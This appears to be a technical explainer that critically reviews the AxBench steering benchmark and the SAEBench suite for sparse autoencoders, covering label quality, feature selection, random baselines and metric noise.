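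Someone building a similar suite could address this problem more directly. The easiest fix is to have one model write both the positive and the negative texts. They could also report scores on the hard negatives separately, to show which methods detect more than vocabulary, and add a small test set of human-written texts, to show how much each score drops outside the generated data. If the bag-of-words classifier's score drops a lot on these tests and DiffMean's doesn't, DiffMean is detecting more than word counts.

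### Details to check before citing AxBench

The preprint has several inconsistencies. None changes the overall ranking, but some would affect anyone who reimplements the suite or quotes its numbers.

The most important concerns detection. Each method scores single tokens, and AxBench has to turn these into one score for the whole text. The preprint's description of the method takes the maximum over tokens:

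$$\hat{y} = \max_i \Psi(h_i)$$

The paper's results section takes the mean of the token scores instead of the maximum, where $\Psi(h_i)$ is the score that a method gives to token $i$. This choice can change how methods rank. If a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge once in a hundred words, a good SAE feature will be high on that mention and zero almost everywhere else. The maximum keeps the full value, while the mean divides it by about a hundred. A method that reacts weakly to every token of a text in GPT-4o mini's style would do better under the mean. A reimplementation should follow Wu and colleagues' released code, which includes the notebook that produced the paper's results.

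The preprint also gives two conflicting sets of win rates, the share of concepts on which a method outscores the SAE, with ties counting as half. The win rates are 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean in the text, but 81.8% and 58.7% in the table. The table is more likely to be right, because its averages follow from its four columns, and ReFT-r1's highest column is 85.2%, so its average can't be 88.0%. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean beat the SAEs in both sets. The preprint's win rates are worth checking against the conference proceedings before quoting them.

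Wu and colleagues also claim that directions mapped from one model to another still outperform other methods, including fine-tuning, but their own results conflict with this. They trained ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts on each model and fitted a linear map (with an offset) from one model's directions to the other's. Directions mapped from the 2B model scored 0.541 at steering the 9B model at layer 20, while directions trained there scored 0.630, which suggests that the two models arrange concepts in similar ways. But in the same setting, LoRA scored 0.602 and LoReFT 0.777.

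One of the printed examples also looks wrong. Its heading describes a ReFT-r1 answer as fluent but irrelevant, and the answer is about picnics and laughter, with nothing about natural selection. Yet it is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. All three of its ratings match those in the previous example, where ReFT-r1 had failed to add the concept, so someone probably copied them by mistake. If they are real, the judge made a serious error. The answer would score 0 either way, but a reader who plans to rely on GPT-4o mini as a judge should rate a sample of answers by hand first.

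### A new method on its inventors' own benchmark

ReFT-r1 is a new method from the group that designed AxBench, and LoReFT comes from an earlier paper by largely the same group. Leaving aside full fine-tuning, which was tested on 20 concepts, the two best methods other than prompting are LoReFT and LoRA, followed by ReFT-r1. The benchmark and ReFT-r1 reflect the same ideas about what matters, though this doesn't imply that anyone rigged the comparison. AxBench scores detection and steering, and ReFT-r1's objective has a part for each. AxBench's training data also suit methods that learn one direction from a few labelled examples, as ReFT-r1 does.

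GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and the steering prompts, and it also judges the answers. A method trained on GPT-4o mini's examples of "business-related terms" is therefore judged by GPT-4o mini on whether its answers contain business-related terms. This gives an advantage to ReFT-r1, LoRA and LoReFT, and to some extent prompting, but not to the SAEs, which don't use the examples. The advantage may be small, but measuring it would take a second judge from a different family of models.

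The choice of training settings could also have favoured some methods over others, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wu and colleagues tuned each trained method separately on ten concepts that also appear among the 500, but ten is too few to matter much. They lacked the compute to tune the one-direction methods, including ReFT-r1, for steering, so they used the settings that worked best at detection. None of these methods was therefore tuned on the steering score, and any rival with more to gain from such tuning than ReFT-r1 would look worse than it should.

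How much to trust each result depends on whether it favours the authors' own method, ReFT-r1. The most credible finding is that prompting beats ReFT-r1 by a wide margin on the 9B model, because the authors had reason to hope for the opposite. They could have left prompting out, as many steering papers did, and reported a method that more than doubled DiffMean's score. The finding that ReFT-r1 beats DiffMean, 0.543 to 0.239, favours their method and needs more independent support. The design of the test alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the size of the gap could easily change with other concepts or another judge. The SAEs' low score also favours the authors indirectly, since ReFT-r1 is meant to replace SAEs.

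The argument for replacement is partly about cost. Generating the 144 examples costs about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. Potts estimates that the computation to train GemmaScope would cost $210,000 to $350,000. GemmaScope does offer more, since it covers many layers and its features can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to list. But for someone who already has a list of concepts, the cheaper method also performed better.

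### Running a new method through the suite

Wu and colleagues' repository includes the generated texts, so someone testing a new method doesn't have to create them. They train the method on the 500 concepts of a setting, generate the steered answers, and run the evaluation twice. The first run uses the selection instructions to choose a strength for each concept, and the second scores the method on the test instructions at that strength. It would be easy to report the first run's score by mistake, which would overstate the method's performance.

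The original steering scores only measure how well a method gets a model to express a concept. Many safety uses need the reverse, such as stopping a model from discussing a subject, and a direction that adds a topic well may be poor at removing it. The repository now includes suppression tests, which authors who claim to remove behaviours should use.

The repository also has a leaderboard, which anyone can submit changes to. It ranks prompting but leaves out LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning, because it is for methods with a single direction. Its averages don't always cover the same settings. HyperSteer, a later method, ranks first with 0.917, ahead of prompting's 0.894, but it has scores for only two of the four settings. On those two, prompting averages 0.903, so HyperSteer's lead falls from 0.023 to 0.014.

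## Checking that every method in the suite was set up fairly

A method can lose on a benchmark because it is worse than the others or because it was set up badly, and the scores alone don't show which. In AxBench, for example, SAEs averaged 0.165 at steering, against 0.894 for prompting, and three groups have since tested how much better SAEs do with a different set-up.

### What a wrong label does to a good feature

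Wu and colleagues took each concept from a feature's Neuronpedia description and steered with that feature, so the SAEs' score depends on the description. The description may be wrong about which texts activate the feature. Even if it is right, amplifying the feature may do something else.

Either mistake can give a fluent, helpful answer an overall score of 0, because the judge checks the answer for the concept named in the label and doesn't find it. The same answer could score 2 with a correct label.

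It's possible to estimate how bad the labels would have to be to explain the result on their own. On the 9B model at layer 20, the SAEs scored 0.191 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. Suppose that correctly labelled features steer as well as ReFT-r1 and mislabelled ones always score 0. Then the share $q$ of wrong labels satisfies

$$0.630\,(1 - q) = 0.191, \qquad q \approx 0.70$$

Seventy per cent is a lot, though less absurd if "wrong" includes every feature whose effect on the output doesn't match its description.

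No SAEs existed for the chat version of the smaller 2B model, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version. The mismatch probably had little effect, since the SAEs scored about the same on the 2B model (0.177 and 0.151) as on the 9B model (0.191 and 0.140), where the SAE and model versions matched.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One input feature, in layer 8 of a Gemma model, responds to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "the word primary" would be accurate, but steering with the feature would still fail. This may also be why picking the best detector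 for each concept didn't improve steering for Wu and colleagues.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they keep the top 20. They then run the model on the neutral text "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

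$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without it. It needs no labelled examples and, in practice, only one run of the model per feature. In a random sample of features from every layer of the two Gemma models, about 60% scored below 0.01.

They then reran AxBench's SAE test on the 9B model and dropped features with low output scores. In this table, the rows marked "original" are Wu and colleagues' scores:

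| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the original scores, and their rerun beat those scores before they had filtered anything. At layer 31 the rerun raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, about three quarters of the total gain, and filtering then raised it to 0.470. At layer 20 filtering accounts for most of the gain. They suggest that the gain from the rerun may come from an unstable judge or from different test instructions, because Wu and colleagues didn't release theirs. If either can cause a change as large as the one at layer 31, scores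 in the other rows might have changed in a rerun too.

Filtering also changes which concepts the average covers. Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so dropping a feature appears to drop its concept as well. The filtered SAE score is then an average over the concepts that SAEs handle best, while the ReFT-r1 and LoRA scores are averages over all 500. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts and report how many remain, because the higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a dropped concept.

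Arad and colleagues also write that the SAEs reach 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scores 0.602. The best representation-based method in their table is ReFT-r1, and the SAEs reach 86.7% of its score. At layer 31, the SAEs beat ReFT-r1. Prompting scores about twice as high as the filtered SAEs at both layers.

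Steering with several features still requires choosing them well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in experiments on three tasks, no SAE steering method improved steadily as the researchers added more of its top-ranked features.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Another possibility is that SAEs with clearer features would have done better than the ones AxBench used. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, 30 on each of three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's test, in which a language model describes a feature from 15 passages and then uses the description to guess which of 14 new passages activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure, on 100 features per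 SAE.

Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298 for these two rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse. A description can therefore predict very accurately when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to its effect in steering.

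Before feature selection, the SAEs averaged between 0.133 and 0.171 on the three models, close to AxBench's 0.165. This is useful support for Wu and colleagues because another group found it with newly trained SAEs. Selecting features by output score raised the average on the 9B model from 0.142 to 0.255, less than half of what Arad and colleagues got at the same layer. The two groups used different SAEs and concepts, so a gap isn't surprising, but it suggests that the benefit of filtering depends a lot on the set-up.

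Wang and colleagues also propose their own selection measure, based on how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. It reached 0.289 on the 9B model, 0.328 on the 2B model and 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, although the average scores they list for the three models imply about 30%. They also formed several groups of features for each SAE, some with as few as one feature, and kept the group that steered best. The best of several small, noisy groups will look good even if the measure is useless, so a fair control would form the same number of random groups and keep the best.

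The paper's most surprising claim is that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after feature selection (tau = −0.069). But that tau measures the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

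### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with human ones. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and ran them through the 9B Gemma. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They predicted that the post had a given tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored each feature-tag pair by how well the predictions matched the real tags, adjusting for how common each tag was. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs.

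On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench paper. Prompting still scored higher, but this paper plots its main scores without listing them, so readers have to estimate the gap from a chart. The settings were chosen on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a reasonable check against overfitting. Results there were broadly similar. The same approach didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

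The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the methods were tested on different concepts. Wu and colleagues trained and tested LoRA on 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs on short everyday tags that had already been matched to a feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen think this may be because the model understands simpler labels better. If so, LoRA would probably also have improved, and its 2025 score is too low for a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues estimate that generating training examples costs less than a cent per concept, so rerunning LoRA on the new tags would mostly take computing time.

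The prompting comparison is better evidence because both methods had the same tags. In that comparison, the gap in concept ratings mostly closed, so the selected features bring up their topics nearly as reliably as a prompt does. The SAEs' remaining losses must come mostly from answers that stray from the instruction or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

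Better labels explain only part of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random ones when both had their original Neuronpedia labels. So the procedure also picks features that are easier to steer with, or that Neuronpedia labelled well. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but AxBench tests whether SAEs can steer towards a concept that somebody else has chosen, which is harder.

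Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they selected the strength "for each method independently for every concept". They also plot how often each strength came out best across the 500 concepts, which would make no sense if every concept shared one strength. Only the released code can confirm that the runs followed this description.

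AxBench picks each strength using five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen use 15 of their 20 and test on the other five, repeating this with different splits. This smaller difference may matter because their choice of strength should be less noisy. However, they also tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels and found scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so the strength procedure is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

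### A checklist for reading a loss

When a method loses on a benchmark, the following checks help tell a bad method from a bad set-up. The last column gives the evidence for AxBench's SAEs.

| Possible cause | How to check | Evidence for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Label quality | Steer with a sample of features, note what the answers have in common and compare it with the labels | Features matched to human tags did better, but prompting improved on those tags too |
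| Feature selection | Choose features by their effect on the output, report how many concepts remain and score every method on those | In Arad and colleagues' rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 |
| Strength selection | Confirm that each concept got its own strength, chosen on separate instructions, and that the best strength isn't at the edge of the range | Wu and colleagues did choose it per concept; five instructions may be too few |
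| Layer | Test several layers and let every method use its best one | Inconsistent: layer 20 beat layer 31 in the original run and lost to it in the rerun |
| Judge errors | Read a sample of the zeros by hand and score them with a second judge | Some clear mistakes, but no good measurement of how often they happen |

Layer matters because, according to Arad and colleagues, features in the first half of a model mostly have output scores near zero, while high scores appear in roughly the last third. Layer 20 of the 9B model is just under halfway through its 42 layers, so SAEs should do worse there than at layer 31. They did in the rerun, but not in Wu and colleagues' original test. Because the order differed between the two runs, neither supports a conclusion about which layer is best.

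A mistaken rating from the judge doesn't always change an answer's score. Jørgensen and Hansen list four failures in which the judge rated the concept 0 even though the answer contained it or something close to it. One of these answers, for the tag "training", is a drawing of a house made of the word "hypertrophy". Three of the four would have scored 0 anyway, because another rating was also 0. The fourth, a sentence about a horse for "cavalry", would have scored at least 1 with a more generous judge. Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers. The students were more generous than the judge, GPT-4o mini, on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

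The first check should be to rerun the original set-up unchanged, because Arad and colleagues' scores moved so much before they had fixed anything. This rerun is also the only way to tell how much of a later improvement comes from the fix.

Anyone who improves the losing method should put the same effort into the winning ones. AxBench used one prompt per concept, without choosing among alternatives. An author who picks the best SAE features on some instructions could also have GPT-4o mini write several prompts and pick the best on the same instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This training explains why prompting wins, but it isn't a flaw in the set-up, and someone choosing a way to control a model has no reason to correct for it.

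## Testing a sparse autoencoder against random and simple features

AxBench tests whether SAEs can do particular jobs. Researchers who design SAEs ask more broadly whether a new design is better than existing ones. Most used to judge this by measuring reconstruction at a given number of active features per token. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they doubted that reconstruction tracks what users want. An SAE with unlimited features could in theory give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

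### What SAEBench contains

The suite has more than 200 SAEs in seven designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. The ReLU design penalises large feature values, and P-annealing changes the shape of that penalty during training. TopK keeps only the largest feature values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies by token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, and each group must reconstruct the activation on its own, which pushes general concepts into the smallest group.

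Karvonen and colleagues trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, at six levels of sparsity from about 20 to 640 active features per token. Every SAE saw the same data in the same order, so the data can't explain a difference in scores. The suite then scores each SAE on eight metrics:

| Metric | How the score works | Comparisons, besides principal components |
|---|---|---|
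| Loss recovered | The SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The score is the share of the model's next-token prediction quality that survives. | Real activations score 1; activations set to zero score 0 |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to guess which new texts activate it. | MLP neurons; single entries of the residual stream |
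| Sparse probing | A linear probe tries to recognise a concept from one, two or five features. | Single entries of the residual stream |
| RAVEL | Copying features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan and still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at the two. | A supervised search for the right directions, which scores 0.87 |
| Feature absorption | A general feature such as "starts with S" may fail on some S-words because a more specific feature has taken over. The score falls as this happens more. | None |
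| Unlearning | Forcing biology features to negative values should lower accuracy on dangerous-biology questions and leave other subjects alone. | None |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier learns professions from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The score is how much of this bias disappears when the gender features are removed. | A classifier trained on the intended label scores 1 |
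| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one class, such as dentists, should damage the probe for dentists and no other probe. The score is the difference in damage. | None |

### Sparse probing, step by step

Suppose the concept is "this biography describes a nurse". Karvonen and colleagues take 4,000 biographies for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each one to 128 tokens. They run each text through the model and the SAE and average every feature's value over the tokens, so each text becomes a list with one number per feature. For feature $j$ they compute

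$$d_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{nurses}}(\bar z_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{others}}(\bar z_j)$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average value in a text. They keep the $k$ features with the largest differences, fit a linear probe to those $k$ numbers, and measure its accuracy on the test texts. The final score is an average over 35 such yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, European languages, programming languages and news topics.

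The main results use $k = 1$, which tests whether a concept has a feature of its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the metric five times on a GemmaScope SAE with 65,000 features. Accuracy averaged 0.722 with one feature and 0.852 with five.

A probe on single entries of the residual stream scored 0.65 on the same layer. This is a weak baseline, because nobody expects one entry to correspond to one concept. The obvious upper reference is a probe that reads the whole activation. Karvonen and colleagues mention one only in an appendix about another model, Pythia-1B, where it got 94% right. Reporting the score of such a probe beside every SAE's score would show how much information about the concept a single feature misses.

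### Which baselines ship with the suite

Karvonen and colleagues include principal components in all the paper's charts, treating each component as if it were an SAE feature. Together the components reconstruct activations perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every token, about 2,300 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They are therefore a baseline for whether features are meaningful, but not for sparse reconstruction. The SAEs' lead over them in sparse probing grows considerably between $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. The only control for the model is a set of SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B, which isn't part of the standard scores.

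SAEBench reports no results for SAEs with random features. It doesn't compare SAEs with DiffMean or a whole-activation probe in sparse probing, or with any other method in unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a variety of criteria. SAEBench is therefore good for choosing between SAEs but poor for deciding whether to use one at all.

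Even a comparison between SAEs depends on how well each one was trained. In the December 2024 beta of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then trained them with a better recipe, and in the March 2025 release ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The researchers think the ReLU SAEs scored well in the beta because a large share of their features were dead, meaning they never activated.

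### Better reconstruction doesn't mean better features

Karvonen and colleagues' main finding is that gains on proxy metrics, such as reconstruction, don't reliably carry over to practical performance. The clearest case is Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but, between 40 and 200 active features per token, did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. P-annealing SAEs avoided absorption better than Gated SAEs but did worse on loss recovered.

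"Practical" is a generous description of these metrics. Unlearning is the only one of the eight that resembles something a user would do, and Gemma did well enough to measure it on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. The other metrics are also proxies. The results show that reconstruction is a poor guide to the rest of the suite, which matters mostly if the other metrics measure something real.

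Matryoshka's advantage often disappears above 200 active features, which partly supports developers who prefer to optimise reconstruction. At that density, ReLU SAEs had the best sparse probing scores, although they were the worst at reconstruction. Which design looks best depends on the density a researcher picks, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several densities between 20 and 200.

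### SAEs trained on a random model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) proposed training SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they found that SAEs produce seemingly interpretable features even on such a model. If so, an interpretable feature isn't evidence that the model learned the concept.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of this test, training TopK SAEs with 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's trained weights and once with its random starting weights. On automated interpretability, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's, and both far outscored single residual stream entries. The trained model's SAEs had a much larger lead on sparse probing and SCR. At probing, the random model's SAEs did about as well as single residual stream entries,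 or worse. On TPP, the random model's SAEs scored higher than the trained model's.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that they designed the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model. TPP measures how much a probe's accuracy changes, and whole-activation probes start at 84% accuracy on the random model against 94% on the trained one, so the two models' TPP scores aren't comparable. Karvonen and colleagues also scored descriptions differently from Heap and colleagues, which may explain why their results differ.

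This supports the suite's rankings but not the use of a high interpretability score as evidence about the model. As with the random versions of BERT, information about the input words is still preserved, and a feature for one word is easy to describe and predict. The score is then accurate, even though training the model contributed little to it.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the model trained and randomised the SAE. They built three versions of each SAE and trained them on the same data as the ordinary one:

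- In the frozen decoder version, the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, can learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction starts random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, so chance determines which texts activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

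If a metric rewards learned features, the ordinary SAE should beat all three easily. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with 160 active features per token:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
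| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to establish that features are meaningful.

The random versions don't match the trained SAEs as closely as the paper's abstract suggests. It compares random scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for RAVEL with 0.72 for the trained SAEs on each, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single random version matches the trained SAEs on both tasks. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With five features,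 the frozen decoder makes about a third more errors than the trained SAE (20.3% against 15.1%).

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because the benchmark averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. On layer 19, all the versions, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because none of the edits worked. A "no edit" row in the results would make this clear.

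It's also debatable how random the soft-frozen version is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of any given true feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.3, RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and single-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These small drops support their view that high scores on these metrics don't require well-aligned features.

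They also found that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starting point early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had barely changed.

Korznikov and colleagues defend testing features one at a time, which SAE researchers might call unfair on the grounds that features work as groups. They argue that people label and steer with individual features, and they report that even with five features the gap between trained SAEs and the best random version was only 3 to 8%. They present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems the right reading.

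In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK recovered far more of the true features than the other three designs. It had no comparable advantage on real activations, and they attribute its success to the simplified set-up. But the other designs' failure may not carry over to real models either. They reply that real activations are harder because real features are correlated, while the synthetic ones were independent.

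### SAE probes against ordinary probes

When labelled examples are available, the natural alternative to an SAE is a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* According to Chanin, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when training data were scarce, labels were wrong, or test texts differed from the training texts. SAEs might have been expected to help in these conditions, since a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less able to fit noise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related task.

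Karvonen and colleagues had described sparse probing as a diagnostic that tests whether the SAE has isolated a concept, not whether anyone should classify texts this way. That is a fair defence of the metric, but it doesn't support recommending SAE features as classifiers. A probing test can't check the other common defence, that SAEs can discover unlabelled concepts.

The comparison improved SAEBench, which now has a second version of sparse probing called sae-probes, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. The new version uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each probe by cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the training data.

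### How much of a difference is noise

Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to be reproducible, and with a fixed random seed it may be. Another seed gives another score, however, and Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, measured how much it moves. He ran six of the evaluations five times each on one unchanged SAE. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single runs must differ by at least

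$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before a reader can be 95% confident that the difference isn't from the seed. (The 2.776 comes from the t-distribution for five runs.)

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
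| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. On single-feature probing it is 0.035. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in Korznikov and colleagues' test differed by 0.029, so one run of each couldn't have reliably told them apart. Training presumably adds variation that rerunning the test doesn't capture, because the trained SAE's standard deviation across Korznikov and colleagues' three seeds was 0.026, about three times what Chanin got from rerunning the test on one SAE.

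Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, which is the kind of comparison SAE developers usually make. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the four with confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On several of the remaining metrics, a different SAE scored best for each seed. The metrics were better at distinguishing SAEs that differed a lot.

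Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that benchmarks built on language models are too noisy to detect small improvements in design, and propose artificial data in which the true features are known. They presented the work at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Each artificial activation is

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero for most features) and $b$ is a constant. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds form trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" rules out "bird".

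The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs are presumably also smaller than the number of concepts in a model. The main score pairs each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and averages the similarity:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Matryoshka SAEs scored best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, reconstructed well without learning the true features. These results are better evidence for Karvonen and colleagues' main finding than SAEBench could provide, because the quality of the features is known here.

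Chanin then used the artificial data to check SAEBench's metrics on 35 SAEs. Sparse probing followed true quality fairly well, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. TPP with 10 features removed had a correlation of −0.03. SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On the real Gemma model, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed also fell as the SAEs were trained longer. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics, which weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics they won.

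Karvonen and colleagues had already written that the rankings break down at 500 features, which are too many for a person to inspect, and used 20 for their main results. That answers only part of the criticism, because SCR was also negatively correlated with true quality at 50 features, and at 10 it fell during training for two of four SAEs. However, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin varied the settings of the artificial data, so the results also depend on those arbitrary settings.

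Like Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, SynthSAEBench assumes that the theory behind SAEs is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and call their suite a lower-bound test. An SAE design that fails when the theory holds is unlikely to work on real models, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

### One change, two metrics

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a few unusually large values that appear in many models' activations. In some models these put more than 90% of the variation along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can explain most of the variance by rebuilding that direction and little else. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

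$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance and left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Their fix is to subtract the direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back afterwards. They then ran an automated interpretability test on the 100 features whose removal hurt the model most. One language model wrote descriptions of the features and another used them. On Pythia-1.4B the AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.732, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when the two language models swapped roles. It rose clearly on five of eight models. But the accuracy of probes on 20 features, averaged over four datasets, changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

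The two results are consistent because the tests look at different features. The interpretability test used the features that mattered most to the model. In the affected models, most of these were fragments of the large direction, and an average of 47 of the top 50 didn't reappear when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE with another seed. The fragments are only about 1% of all features, and a probe that picks the 20 most informative features for sentiment can mostly ignore them. Both tests were needed, since the interpretability gain alone would have suggested a much better SAE and the probing result alone would have missed the repair.

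The finding mostly favors SAEs, since it attributes some features' poor reproducibility to a fixable problem in the training data. Users can even keep an existing SAE and drop the affected features from the ranking. But the gain doesn't extend to SAEBench's main model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The direction carries less of the variance there, and interpretability fell after the change.

### Running a new SAE through the suite

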